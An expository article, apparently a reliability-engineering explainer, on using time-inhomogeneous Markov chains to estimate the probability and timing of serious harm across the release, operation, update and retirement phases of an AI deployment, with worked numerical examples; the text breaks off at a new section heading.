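# Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains for Modelling Risk Across the Life of an AI Deployment

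## Markov chains, hazard and the life of an AI deployment

A Markov chain models something that moves between a fixed set of states one step at a time, where the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In a time-inhomogeneous chain, these probabilities can also change from one step to the next. Engineers use such chains to model missions and operations whose dangers differ by phase. An AI service also has phases: release, use, modification and eventual shutdown. Analysts can use the chain to calculate the probability that the service has caused serious harm by a given date, and how much each phase contributes to it.

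### States and the transition matrix

Three states are enough to begin with. In the normal state, the system works as intended. In the degraded state, a fault is present but has not yet caused serious harm. For example, an agent may hold a permission it should never have had, but not have misused it. The third state is serious harm. Each step of the chain is a fixed unit, such as a week or a thousand tasks.

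The transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The figures below come from an exercise in the textbook chapter *Markov Chains* (2011), in which the states 0, 1 and 2 have no assigned meaning. The figures are far higher than people would tolerate in any service, but they keep the arithmetic short.

| From | To normal | To degraded | To serious harm |
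| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Degraded | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Serious harm | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the system must be in some state after the step, even if it stays where it was. The 1 in the bottom row makes serious harm an absorbing state, which the system never leaves. Companies do repair a system after an accident and carry on, but because harm is absorbing here, the chain models only the time to the first accident.

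The Markov property is the assumption that the past adds nothing once the present state is known. If X<sub>n</sub> is the state after n steps, then

Pr(X<sub>n+1</sub> = j | X<sub>0</sub>, X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub> = i) = Pr(X<sub>n+1</sub> = j | X<sub>n</sub> = i).

Under the matrix above, a system that became degraded yesterday and one that has been degraded for a year both have a 0.2 chance of causing serious harm in the next step. This is a strong assumption, but it still allows the probabilities to depend on the date. *Markov Chains* includes a time label in the general one-step probability for this reason, and drops it only because most of the chains the book studies do not need it.

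To follow the system forward, write its chances of being in each state as a row and multiply the row by the matrix. A system that starts out normal has the row (1, 0, 0), and after one step (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). For the second step, add up every route into each state:

- Normal: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.55
- Degraded: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.24
- Serious harm: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.21

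A third multiplication gives (0.457, 0.230, 0.313). The last entry is the probability that serious harm has happened by then. It can only grow.

### Hazard

The cumulative probability of serious harm is often less useful than the hazard, which is the probability of serious harm in the next step given none so far. In the example, the probability that harm has happened is 0.10 by the first step and 0.21 by the second, so the hazard of the second step is (0.21 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.122.

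*Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines the hazard rate as the rate of failure among the survivors. It compares the rate to a car's speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may be different a moment later. If N units are still working at the start of their thirteenth month and r of them fail during that month of 720 hours, the estimated rate is r / (N × 720) per hour. Dividing by N alone gives a probability per month, which is the form that a chain with monthly steps uses.

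NIST restricts the term "hazard" to first failures in populations that are not repaired. For systems that are repaired and can fail again, its handbook uses a rate of occurrence of failures instead. The three-state chain meets this restriction because serious harm can happen only once in it. Moves between the normal and degraded states are faults and repairs, which can happen many times, so their frequency is a separate quantity from the hazard.

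Over the first four steps of the example, the hazard is 0.100, 0.122, 0.130 and 0.133, and it levels off at about 0.135. It rises even though the matrix stays the same, because the mix of surviving systems changes. Every system starts out normal, but after three steps about a third of those that have caused no harm are degraded, and a degraded system in this example is twice as likely as a normal one to cause harm at each step. A rising hazard therefore does not prove that conditions have got worse.

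### One matrix for ever, or a sequence

If the same matrix P governs every step, the chain is time-homogeneous, and the row after n steps is the starting row multiplied by P<sup>n</sup>. If each step i has its own matrix P<sub>i</sub>, the chain is time-inhomogeneous, and the row after n steps is the starting row multiplied by P<sub>1</sub>P<sub>2</sub>…P<sub>n</sub>. The arithmetic is no harder, but the probability that a normal system causes harm within ten steps now depends on the date those steps begin, whereas in a time-homogeneous chain it is the same for every start date.

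The order of the matrices also affects the chance of harm. Suppose one step is a supervised trial in which harm cannot happen, a normal system becomes degraded with probability 0.1, and a degraded one recovers with probability 0.8. The other step uses the table above. If the trial comes second, the chance of harm over both steps is 0.10. If it comes first, the chance is 0.11, because one system in ten is degraded when the second step begins. The difference is small here, but averaging the two steps into one matrix would hide it.

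With a fixed matrix like the one above, serious harm is certain eventually because it can be reached from every other state. Real deployments also stop for ordinary reasons, so a chain for a whole deployment needs another absorbing state, completed retirement. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the classic example of a chain with two absorbing states, in which a drunkard walks left or right at random along a street until he reaches either his home or the bar, and stays there. For a deployment, the quantity of interest is then the probability that serious harm occurs before retirement.

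### Four things called "stationary" or "constant"

The two words turn up throughout this literature, attached to four different things.

*Markov Chains* uses the term "stationary transition probabilities" when the transition matrix does not change over time, though "time-homogeneous" is the safer term. With an unchanging matrix, an engineer can pool observations from every date to estimate it, then take its powers to calculate transition probabilities over any number of steps.

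A long-run distribution over states, often called the stationary distribution, describes the row of state probabilities and not the transition matrix. In one of the chapter's problems, a production line makes a defective item with probability 0.01 after a good one and 0.88 after a defective one. Whatever the first item is, the share of defective items settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.12), or about 7.7%. An engineer can use such a figure to budget for inspection or spare parts over years of running. The long-run distribution doesn't help with serious harm, because in the three-state chain it puts all the probability on harm. The row can still be changing when the matrix is constant. For example, if the first item is good, the second is defective only 1% of the time, not 7.7%. Matrices that differ from step to step can also all preserve the same distribution.

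A constant failure rate is the most convenient kind for engineers. Only the exponential distribution of lifetimes has one, and NIST lists the consequences: a single number λ describes the whole life, the mean time to failure is 1/λ, and for equipment repaired after each failure, the number of failures by time T follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. Tests are also easy to plan, because a thousand machines running for an hour yield as much information about λ as one machine running for a thousand hours. The mean can mislead, though. At λ = 0.01 per hour it is 100 hours, but 63% of units fail before then. The three-state example doesn't have a constant failure rate, even though its matrix never changes. When the rate changes over time, NIST approximates it with a separate constant rate for each week or month. A time-inhomogeneous chain works in much the same way, but with a separate transition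 matrix for each period instead of a single rate.

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a program's operational profile as the inputs it receives and their relative frequencies. The program's environment determines this profile. In the paper's simplest model, expected failures grow in proportion to running time. This model applies when both the software and its profile stay the same, as with a program permanently installed in a computer terminal. If the profile is stable and testers draw their cases from it at random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. If customers start to use the program differently, the two rates can differ even when the code has not changed.

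### Release, operation, update and retirement

For an AI service, the software and the profile can both change in the same week, and different people control them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a deployed system as a combination of data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems. Up to four parties are involved. A developer trains the model, which sets its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A host runs the model on servers. An application builder writes the standing instructions, or system prompt, and connects tools such as a browser or a payment system. Users supply the tasks. One company may fill several of these roles.

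| Phase | Weights | Prompts and tools | Permissions | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Developer chooses the version | Builder writes and connects them | Builder or customer grants the first set | Staff or a trial group, then the public |
| Operation | Usually fixed | Usually fixed, though tools' outputs vary | Users approve or refuse single actions | New people and tasks arrive |
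| Update | Developer may replace them | Builder or developer may revise them | Builder or customer may widen or narrow them | May notice nothing |
| Retirement | Developer or host withdraws access | Builder moves them to a successor or shuts them down | Customer should revoke them | Move elsewhere or stop |

Developers rarely release a model all at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards each time access widens: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders do. For agents that operate a computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment as the stage that binds tools, sessions and permissions to the model. An error that would have produced a wrong sentence before deployment can delete a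 file afterwards, even though the weights may be the same.

The risk from a deployed AI system may change even if the provider changes nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent receives a mixture of user requests, harmless page content and text that an attacker may have planted. This mixture changes as the users and the web change. Time in operation is also a poor measure of use, since one agent may idle while another works all night. Pan and colleagues therefore measure exposure in units such as miles, task-hours or tool calls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists post-release monitoring among its sources for risk assessment.

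An update need not involve new weights. In the spring of 2026 the developer Anthropic investigated complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. It went back to the old default on April 7.
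- On March 26 it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of the agent's messages. It removed the line on April 20, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the same weights were running in two deployments and only one had changed. Within Claude Code, each change affected a different share of the traffic on its own schedule, and together they looked like a vague, general decline that Anthropic could not at first reproduce. These were faults of quality, not serious harms, but they show that it may be hard to tell from complaints alone when a matrix changes, and that a modeller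 needs the provider's change log.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classifies models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired, and commits to giving customers at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires. Requests to a retired model fail. On September 30, 2026, for instance, the company announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30 and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* states that Amazon's Bedrock service keeps a model for at least 12 months after launch, and that its schedule may differ from the developer's. Retirement is the final state for a model, but a company whose product runs on that model has to update by the same date, putting a new model under old prompts and permissions. Anthropic advises customers to test the replacement well beforehand. Anyone building a chain therefore has to specify whose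 deployment it describes.

A time-inhomogeneous chain can represent some of these events easily. If an agent gains access to a payment system on a known day, the engineer writes a new matrix that starts on that day. If a permission granted too freely at release leads to an accident only months later, the chain can represent the lingering fault by staying in the degraded state until then. Other changes are harder to represent. The danger may depend on how long a fault has gone unnoticed, or on what the system has learned from its own earlier work, and the date and the current state don't show either of these. For each deployment, the engineer therefore has to work out which changes in risk can be written as a change of matrix.

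## Choosing the states and phases

One way to put phases into a chain is to give each phase its own transition matrix. Another is to make the phase a state, so that a system moves from release to operation just as it moves from normal to degraded.

### Phases as matrices, phases as states

Suppose a deployment has four phases (release, operation, update and retirement), and the system can be normal or degraded in each. If each phase has its own transition matrix, the chain needs only four states: normal, degraded, serious harm and retired. It also needs four matrices and a schedule of when each applies. If the phase is instead part of the state, a single fixed matrix covers ten states: the eight combinations of phase and condition, such as "degraded during an update", plus the two absorbing states, serious harm and retired.

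The two methods differ most in how a phase ends. A fixed matrix gives each phase a constant chance of ending at every step. If that chance is 0.25 a week for the release phase, releases last four weeks on average, but a quarter of them end after one week and a tenth are still going after eight. To model a release phase of exactly four weeks, a fixed matrix needs four copies of the release states, one for each week. A schedule doesn't need the copies, but it moves the system into general operation on a set date, whatever state the system is in. It therefore cannot represent a phase whose length depends on the state, such as a trial that staff extend whenever they find a fault.

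Dugan (1991), in *Automated analysis of phased-mission reliability*, gave a method for missions whose phases change at known times and whose failure and repair rates are constant. Its state space is the union of the states that the phases use, so a condition that occurs in all four phases counts only once. Smotherman and Zemoudeh (1989), in *A non-homogeneous Markov model for phased-mission reliability analysis*, had already proposed a mixture of the two encodings. They treat a phase change as an ordinary transition whose probability depends on the time and is zero outside an interval set for that change. This would suit an update that a provider has promised for some time in March. Random phase lengths are still awkward, and *Reliability modeling of multi state phased mission systems with random phase durations* describes them as a challenge for existing models.

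### Adding the clock to the state

An engineer can turn any sequence of matrices into one fixed matrix by making the date part of the state. Let P<sub>n+1</sub>(i, j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j in step n + 1. The enlarged chain has states such as (i, n), meaning "in state i after n steps", and its transition probabilities are

Pr((i, n) → (j, n + 1)) = P<sub>n+1</sub>(i, j),

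with probability zero of moving to any other date. The next move depends only on the present state, because the present state now includes the date. The enlarged chain is therefore time-homogeneous, and the standard results for absorbing chains apply to it.

The cost is in the number of states. For a deployment that lasts 104 weeks and then retires, the three encodings compare as follows.

| Encoding | States | Matrices |
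| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase selects the matrix | 4 | 4 |
| Phase is part of the state | 10 | 1 |
| Week is part of the state | 210 | 1 |

The 210 states are normal and degraded for each of 104 weeks, plus the two absorbing states, which are not repeated each week. The full matrix has 44,100 entries, but nearly all are zero because the system can move to only four states from any given week, so the matrix is easy to compute with. If each step were a tool call instead of a week, there could be millions of states.

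The statistical problem matters more, because a deployment passes through each dated state at most once and so gives at most one observation of each row. Although the matrix is formally constant, the engineer still has to find probabilities for 104 separate weeks. Dividing the deployment into phases means assuming that many of those weeks share the same probabilities.

The method also relies on a clock that advances predictably. If the transition matrix depends on something random, such as traffic volume, the state has to include that quantity, and the model needs probabilities for how it changes.

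### An underwater vehicle from pre-launch to recovery

In *A Markov Chain state transition approach to establishing critical phases*, Brito and Griffiths (2011) modelled the deployment of autonomous underwater vehicles, which carry out scientific surveys without a crew. Their chain has eleven states and follows the vehicle from pre-launch through operation to recovery. The stages of the deployment are states in the chain, as in the second row of the table above.

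In Brito and Griffiths's method, an analyst first lists the states and decides which moves between them are possible, then assigns a probability to each possible move. For the probabilities, they used the history of one vehicle, Autosub3, which had 63 recorded faults. They sorted the faults by mission phase, a detail that previous analyses had left out. A phase with many trivial faults can be safer than a phase with one grave fault, so they combined the fault counts with expert judgments of how likely the faults were to lead to loss of the vehicle.

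A longer voyage gives the vehicle more opportunity to fail while underway, so Brito and Griffiths built distance-dependent survival statistics into the chain. With an invented loss rate of one per 10,000 km, for example, the probability of surviving the underway stage is exp(−100/10,000), or 0.990, for a voyage of 100 km, and 0.951 for one of 500 km. This entry can change with the mission plan while the rest of the matrix stays the same.

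The chain gives a probability of success for each state and transition, and so for the whole mission. An operator can use these probabilities to find the critical phases. A loss rate per kilometre would hide any danger on deck or during recovery, when the vehicle covers almost no distance.

The skill of the operating team may affect every phase of a mission. Under the Markov property, however, the past affects the next transition only through the current state, and once the vehicle is underway, the state doesn't record who prepared it. If a careless team both prepares and recovers the vehicle badly, the risks in those two phases are correlated, but the chain treats them as independent. The analyst could add the team to the state, but with two teams this would roughly double the number of states and halve the data for each. The same problem arises in AI deployments when the people who grant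 an agent's permissions at release also review its updates. Deployments may also differ in other lasting ways that have no label the analyst could add to the state.

### Rates that follow the telemetry

*A Continuous-Time Degradation Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025) has no mission stages among its states. It gives each subsystem of a vehicle five conditions, from nominal (S0) through warning symptoms, reduced performance and limited capability to critical (S4), and an absorbing state for loss of the vehicle. The rates of moving between conditions depend on telemetry, the stream of measurements from the vehicle and its surroundings. Depth and water temperature affect some rates, and the fading of acoustic signals over distance affects others. Every five minutes the model takes a new table of rates Q<sub>k</sub> and updates the row of state probabilities:

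p<sub>k+1</sub> = p<sub>k</sub> exp(Q<sub>k</sub>Δt).

The matrix exponential turns rates per second into transition probabilities for an interval of length Δt, so this is a time-inhomogeneous chain with a separate matrix for each five-minute period.

The paper applied its method to one coastal mission of about 60 minutes, in which the vehicle descended from 50 m to about 400 m. By the end, the risk was 0.29 for communications, 0.011 for the hull and 0.006 for power. The communications risk passed a warning level of 0.10 after about 20 minutes, at a depth of 167 m. The last part of the dive, below about 342 m, contributed about 27% of the total communications risk. An operator could respond by changing the route or when the vehicle transmits.

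None of these figures is a probability of losing the vehicle. The paper did not calibrate the transition to loss, and it had rates for only three of the seven subsystems. Nor do the figures come from running the whole five-condition chain. They come from adding up one rate λ for each subsystem and converting the sum H into a risk:

H = Σ λΔt, R = 1 − exp(−H).

For communications, H is 0.344, which gives 0.291. The three rates also refer to different moves, so comparing them directly, as the paper does, is misleading. The communications rate is for the move from nominal to limited capability, while the power rate is for the first warning symptoms. The hull rate is for the move from limited capability to critical, so 0.011 would be the chance of that move if the hull had been in limited capability all along.

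The way the paper combines the three probabilities is a further warning. If the subsystems are independent, the chance that at least one of the events occurs is 0.302. But to decide whether to continue or abort, the paper compares a weighted average of the probabilities, 0.079, with an abort threshold of 0.90. Communications has a weight of only 0.25, so even certain failure of the link would add no more than that to the average, and the rule could hardly ever stop a mission because of communications.

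Telemetry lets the model adjust during a mission, but a forecast made beforehand also requires a forecast of the telemetry. For a dive, much of that can come from the planned route. An AI provider could make the transition matrix depend on measurements such as the number of active permissions or the share of an agent's actions that a monitor blocks, but it would have less information for predicting them a year ahead. Brito and Griffiths' approach requires less forecasting because its phases are events that an operator plans and can observe.

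### Defining harm, degradation, suspension and rollback

For an AI deployment, the analyst has to define the states so that two people reading the same records would agree on which state the system was in. The table below gives one possible set of definitions for an agent that processes a company's invoices and can send payments.

| Term | Working definition | Place in the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
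| Serious harm | An unauthorized payment above $10,000 leaves the company, or an outsider obtains its bank details | Absorbing state |
| Degraded operation | A fault is present that could lead to such an event, for example a missing approval check | State |
| Suspension | The company has stopped the agent from taking new work | State that the system can leave |
| Rollback | The company restores an earlier version | Move between states |

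The analyst should define harm before anyone reads the incident log. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to move the $10,000 threshold to reclassify an awkward event. A wrongful payment that the bank blocks causes no serious harm, but the attempt is good evidence that the system was degraded. Payments and leaks could also have separate absorbing states, so that the analyst doesn't have to weigh one against the other in a single number.

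A system can be degraded before anyone notices. An analyst who starts the degraded period on the day of the bug report will count some degraded weeks as normal, which makes the normal state look more dangerous than it is. The analyst has to take the start date from the change log instead, often long after the degradation began.

Suspension lowers the hazard but may not bring it to zero, because payments may already be queued and an attacker may still be able to use the agent's credentials. A suspended system can return to operation, be updated or be retired.

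A rollback may not return the deployment to normal, because the earlier version may have faults of its own and restoring it does not revoke permissions the company has granted in the meantime. Rollbacks also happen on unplanned dates, so a schedule that switches to the new version's matrix on June 1 would keep using it after the company went back to the old version on June 9. If rollbacks are likely enough to matter, the state has to include the version.

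### Where a phase begins and ends

A new phase should start when the risk changes, which may not be when the organization's calendar starts one. In *Temporal Risk on Satellites*, Liu and Sun (2026) make this case for satellites, dividing a mission into windows and scoring the likelihood and impact of an attack from 1 to 5 in each. One of their examples is an attack that sends traffic through a satellite to drain its battery. In sunlight the satellite usually has power to spare, but in the earth's shadow it runs on the battery, so the same traffic can do much more damage. A single high score for the whole orbit would lead operators to restrict traffic unnecessarily, and an average would understate the danger in shadow. Their scores are expert ratings, not transition probabilities, but a Markov model can divide time in the same way. They give windows of the same type the same likelihood score,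 and an analyst could similarly use one transition matrix for every routine update. They also give launch and decommissioning their own windows, the latter because vigilance drops and security loosens.

For the invoice agent, the release phase could begin when it first gets access to live accounts, even if only a few employees use it, because it can do real damage from then on. The update phase could begin when the new version receives its first live request, not when the provider announces it, and end after the old version has stopped receiving requests and the new one has run for a fixed period. Retirement should last until the company revokes the agent's last credential, which may be some time after the model answers its last request.

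Providers often send a new version to a small share of users first, so one service may be in two phases at once. The simplest remedy is to model each customer's deployment separately, which runs one version at a time, and add up the results across customers. If the provider instead assigns versions to individual sessions, the analyst needs a mixed phase with its own transition matrix.

Harm may also occur in a different phase from the one that made it possible. Chen and colleagues distinguish the stage at which a failure becomes visible from the stage that introduced the conditions for it. In a chain, the system enters the degraded state in the earlier phase and moves from degraded to harm in the later one. Tallying accidents by date would wrongly attribute both transitions to the operation phase.

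### Weeks, tasks and tool calls

A week is a natural step for events that follow the calendar, such as updates, staff changes and expiring credentials. Its weakness is that the amount of use varies. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm and the agent performs 10,000 tasks a week, the hazard is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.010 per week.

If the company doubles the workload, the weekly hazard rises to about 0.020, though the agent is no more dangerous on any one task. This change would require a new matrix in a weekly chain but not in a chain with one step per task. However, a chain with one step per task would leave out a month's suspension, because the agent performs no tasks during that time.

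The step also determines which moves the chain can show. Suppose an update introduces a fault on Monday and the fault leads to harm on Thursday. In a weekly chain, the system moves straight from normal to serious harm, skipping the degraded state. To estimate how much it would gain by repairing faults within a day, the company needs steps of a day or less.

A tool call gives the finest detail, but calls vary a great deal. Chen and colleagues observe that a shell command, a text instruction to the operating system, can do the work of many clicks and usually carries more direct authority over files, networks and processes. If an update leads an agent to use commands where it used to click, it makes fewer calls and each may be more dangerous, so the hazard per call rises even if the hazard per invoice stays the same. Calls within one task also share instructions, so a misunderstanding at the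 start may affect all of them.

An analyst can use two chains, one for a single task and one for the whole deployment. The task chain has one step per tool call and gives the probability that a task ends in serious harm. The formula above converts this probability into a weekly figure for the deployment chain. The formula assumes that the agent's condition stays the same during the week and that tasks do not affect one another, so it does not hold if the agent carries a corrupted memory from one invoice to the next.

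### Too few states and too many

When a state is too coarse, the time spent in it starts to predict what happens next, and the Markov property fails. Suppose staff notice 80% of the invoice agent's faults at once and miss the other 20%. In each week, a known fault causes serious harm with probability 0.01 and staff repair it with probability 0.79. For an unnoticed fault, both probabilities are 0.05. A chain that puts all of these faults into one degraded state needs a single probability of harm, but the actual probability rises with time spent in that state. It is 0.018 for systems that have just become degraded, 0.031 for those still degraded a week later, and 0.043 for those still degraded after two weeks, because most of the known faults have gone and most of the unnoticed ones remain.

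Merging two states is safe, however systems are divided between them, if and only if both have the same probability of moving to each of the other states. In a time-inhomogeneous chain, this must hold for every transition matrix. Known and unnoticed faults don't meet this condition, so they need separate states.

Restoring the Markov property can make the state much larger. *ISOMORPH* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain of factories and warehouses one day at a time. The stock on hand at each site does not by itself determine the next day's stock, because goods that left a factory last week may arrive tomorrow. The state also has to include outstanding orders, goods in transit and a running estimate of demand. With 13 sites and 50 products, that comes to more than 2,000 numbers. The simulator can keep track of them because its programmers wrote the rules for how they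 change, but nobody could estimate those rules from a few years of accidents.

In a model of an AI deployment, the number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly with the number of states. If an analyst classifies faults by five types, three levels of severity and whether anyone has noticed them, there are 30 degraded states. With the normal state and the two absorbing ones, each row has 33 entries, of which 32 are free, so the 31 non-absorbing rows need 992 probabilities for each phase. A two-year deployment with weekly steps provides only 104 moves. The analyst can set many entries to zero because those moves are impossible, but most of the others would still have no data. Even the Autosub3 history averages fewer than six faults per state, which helps explain why its model needed expert judgment.

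It is therefore sensible to begin with the four basic states and split one only when its parts differ enough to change a decision and the modeller can tell them apart in the records. Known and unnoticed faults differ enough to change a decision, but the modeller can tell them apart only after someone has found the unnoticed ones.

### How close published AI models come

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits absorbing Markov chains to the logs of AI agents. Each step is one action by the agent, and a run ends in success or failure. The paper assumes that one transition matrix applies throughout a run, and recommends splitting the data if statistical tests reject the fit. Such a chain could serve as the lower of the two levels described above if the analyst added serious harm as an outcome. The chain covers a single run and does not follow a service through updates and retirement.

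Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses a logistics business to model the effect of handing part of a company's process to AI. The business has three stages, demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery, and each can be operational, in minor failure or in major failure. Introducing AI changes the transition matrix by making minor failures rarer and adding a new, low-probability transition to catastrophic failure. In the simulation, the probability that total losses exceed a high threshold rises from 0.04 without AI to 0.06 with some AI and 0.11 with AI at every stage.

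The inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the form of the model. When Perrier simulated the same business with correlated continuous quantities instead of states, full use of AI reduced the probability of passing that version's threshold from 0.17 to 0.05, though the average of the worst 5% of outcomes still got worse. The matrices differ between scenarios but don't change over time, and Perrier leaves "non-stationary Markov frameworks", in which they would, to future research.

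Chen and colleagues cover the whole life cycle in four stages: creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. They offer the stages as a heuristic for finding where failures originate and where to put controls, and give no transition probabilities between them. None of these three works fits a Markov chain to an AI deployment from release to retirement. The Autosub3 model is a closer precedent, but to follow it a company would need a fault history sorted by phase, with a judgment of how close each fault came to causing serious harm.

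## Calculating risk across phases

Once an analyst has chosen the states and phases of a deployment and has a transition matrix for each phase, they can repeatedly multiply the matrices to calculate the probability of serious harm by any date, the hazard in each month, and the amount of harm in each phase.

### From one step to a whole deployment

Let p<sub>n</sub>(j) be the probability that the system is in state j after n steps. To get there, it must have been in some state i one step earlier and then moved from i to j, so

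p<sub>n</sub>(j) = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>n−1</sub>(i) P<sub>n</sub>(i, j),

where P<sub>n</sub> is the transition matrix for step n. This relies on the Markov property, which makes P<sub>n</sub>(i, j) the same whatever route the system took to state i. If p<sub>n</sub> stands for the whole row of probabilities, the equation becomes p<sub>n</sub> = p<sub>n−1</sub>P<sub>n</sub>. The row p<sub>n−1</sub> is in turn p<sub>n−2</sub>P<sub>n−1</sub>, and substituting back to the start gives the ordered product

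p<sub>n</sub> = p<sub>0</sub>P<sub>1</sub>P<sub>2</sub>…P<sub>n</sub>.

The monthly matrix stays the same within a phase, so multiplying it over the months of that phase gives a power of the matrix. Let R, O, U and T be the monthly matrices for release, operation, update and retirement. After two months of release, six of operation, one of update and three of retirement, the row of state probabilities is p<sub>0</sub>R<sup>2</sup>O<sup>6</sup>UT<sup>3</sup>.

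To find the hazard, separate harm from the other states. Let u<sub>n</sub> be the part of the row that covers the normal and degraded states, and S<sub>n</sub> the sum of its entries, which is the probability of no harm so far. Let r<sub>n</sub> be the column of probabilities of moving from each of those two states to harm in step n. Then:

- The new harm in step n is f<sub>n</sub> = u<sub>n−1</sub>r<sub>n</sub>.
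- The cumulative harm is F<sub>n</sub> = f<sub>1</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub> = 1 − S<sub>n</sub>.
- The hazard is h<sub>n</sub> = f<sub>n</sub> / S<sub>n−1</sub>.

Adding up f<sub>n</sub> over the months of a phase gives that phase's share of the harm.

Řezníček, Kohlík and Kubátová, in *Accurate Inexact Calculations of Non-Homogeneous Markov Chains*, use the same approach on models of Czech railway signalling equipment. They divide the equipment's life into several hundred slices, keep the matrix constant within each slice, and read the cumulative probability of failure from the absorbing states. They then convert it into a hazard rate for the slice from t<sub>i</sub> to t<sub>i+1</sub>:

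λ<sub>i</sub> = [ln(1 − F(t<sub>i</sub>)) − ln(1 − F(t<sub>i+1</sub>))] / (t<sub>i+1</sub> − t<sub>i</sub>).

For small values, this rate is almost the same as h<sub>n</sub>. For example, a monthly hazard of 1.87% corresponds to a rate of 1.89% per month. The time slices lengthen as the equipment ages, which suits a signal box that may run for a million hours. An AI deployment would need short slices around every update, including late ones.

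### A twelve-month example

The monthly probabilities in this example are invented. Each phase has one row, and the system starts out normal.

| Phase | Months | Normal to normal | Normal to degraded | Normal to harm | Degraded to normal | Degraded to degraded | Degraded to harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Operation | 6 | 0.97 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
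| Update | 1 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Retirement | 3 | 0.94 | 0.055 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

After the first month the row is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). In the second month, new harm comes from normal systems (0.90 × 0.01) and from degraded ones (0.09 × 0.10), 0.009 in each case, so the cumulative harm is 0.028. Carrying on in the same way gives the whole year:

| Month | Phase | Normal | Degraded | Cumulative harm | Hazard in the month |
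| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Release | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 2 | Release | 85.5% | 11.7% | 2.8% | 1.82% |
| 3 | Operation | 90.0% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 0.66% |
| 4 | Operation | 91.2% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 0.46% |
| 5 | Operation | 91.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.39% |
| 6 | Operation | 91.3% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 0.37% |
| 7 | Operation | 91.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.36% |
| 8 | Operation | 90.7% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 0.36% |
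| 9 | Update | 82.2% | 11.3% | 6.5% | 1.30% |
| 10 | Retirement | 79.5% | 12.4% | 8.1% | 1.64% |
| 11 | Retirement | 77.2% | 13.1% | 9.7% | 1.78% |
| 12 | Retirement | 75.2% | 13.4% | 11.4% | 1.87% |

Release accounts for 2.8 percentage points of the 11.4%, operation for 2.5, the update for 1.2 and retirement for 4.9. Retirement therefore accounts for 43% of the harm, although it takes up only a quarter of the year.

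The hazard also changes within phases, even though the matrix stays fixed. It is 0.66% at the start of operation, because release leaves 12% of the surviving systems degraded, and it falls as staff repair them. During retirement it rises from 1.64% to 1.87% as degraded systems accumulate, because the example assumes that staff repair few faults in a service they are about to close. The hazard in any month of retirement is 0.005 + 0.095 × (the share of surviving systems that are degraded at the start of the month), and that share grows from 12.0% to 14.5% over the phase.

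An operator who saw only the six months of operation would measure an average hazard of 0.435% a month. Extrapolated over a year, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.00435)<sup>12</sup>, or 5.1%, less than half the true figure. Extrapolating from the two months of release gives 15.7%, which is too high. *Simplified Phased-Mission System Analysis for Systems with Independent Component Repairs* (Somani, 1996) gives a similar example for spacecraft. Launch puts severe stress on many components for a few minutes, and an analyst who applies their launch failure rates to the whole mission gets a useless answer.

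### Order, and what a phase contributes

If the company makes its update straight after release, before the six months of operation, the same twelve monthly matrices give a total risk of harm of 10.6% instead of 11.4%. The update creates just as many faults as before, but staff have six months to repair them before retirement, when repairs are rare and faults are most dangerous. The order matters because UO<sup>6</sup> and O<sup>6</sup>U are different matrices. The order would not affect the total risk if normal and degraded systems had the same chance of causing harm within each phase, because the probability of no harm would then be a product of twelve numbers, which can be multiplied in any order.

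Averaging the twelve matrices into one would give 10.9% for the year, which looks close enough, but it would hide how the risk changes from month to month. The hazard would settle at about 1.0% a month, even though the last month is five times as dangerous as the eighth.

Order also complicates the question of how much risk the update adds. Only 1.2 points of harm occur in the update month. If the company skips the update and runs a seventh month of ordinary operation instead, the total falls to 9.1%, a drop of 2.3 points. About 0.9 of these come from the month itself. The other 1.4 come from retirement, which would begin with 4% of the surviving systems degraded instead of 12%. An operator planning staff cover needs to know when harm is likely to occur, and so needs the first figure. For deciding whether the update is worth making, 2.3 points is the relevant one. (Such differences don't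 generally add up to the total when calculated for every phase, because the phases affect one another.)

### Linking matrices

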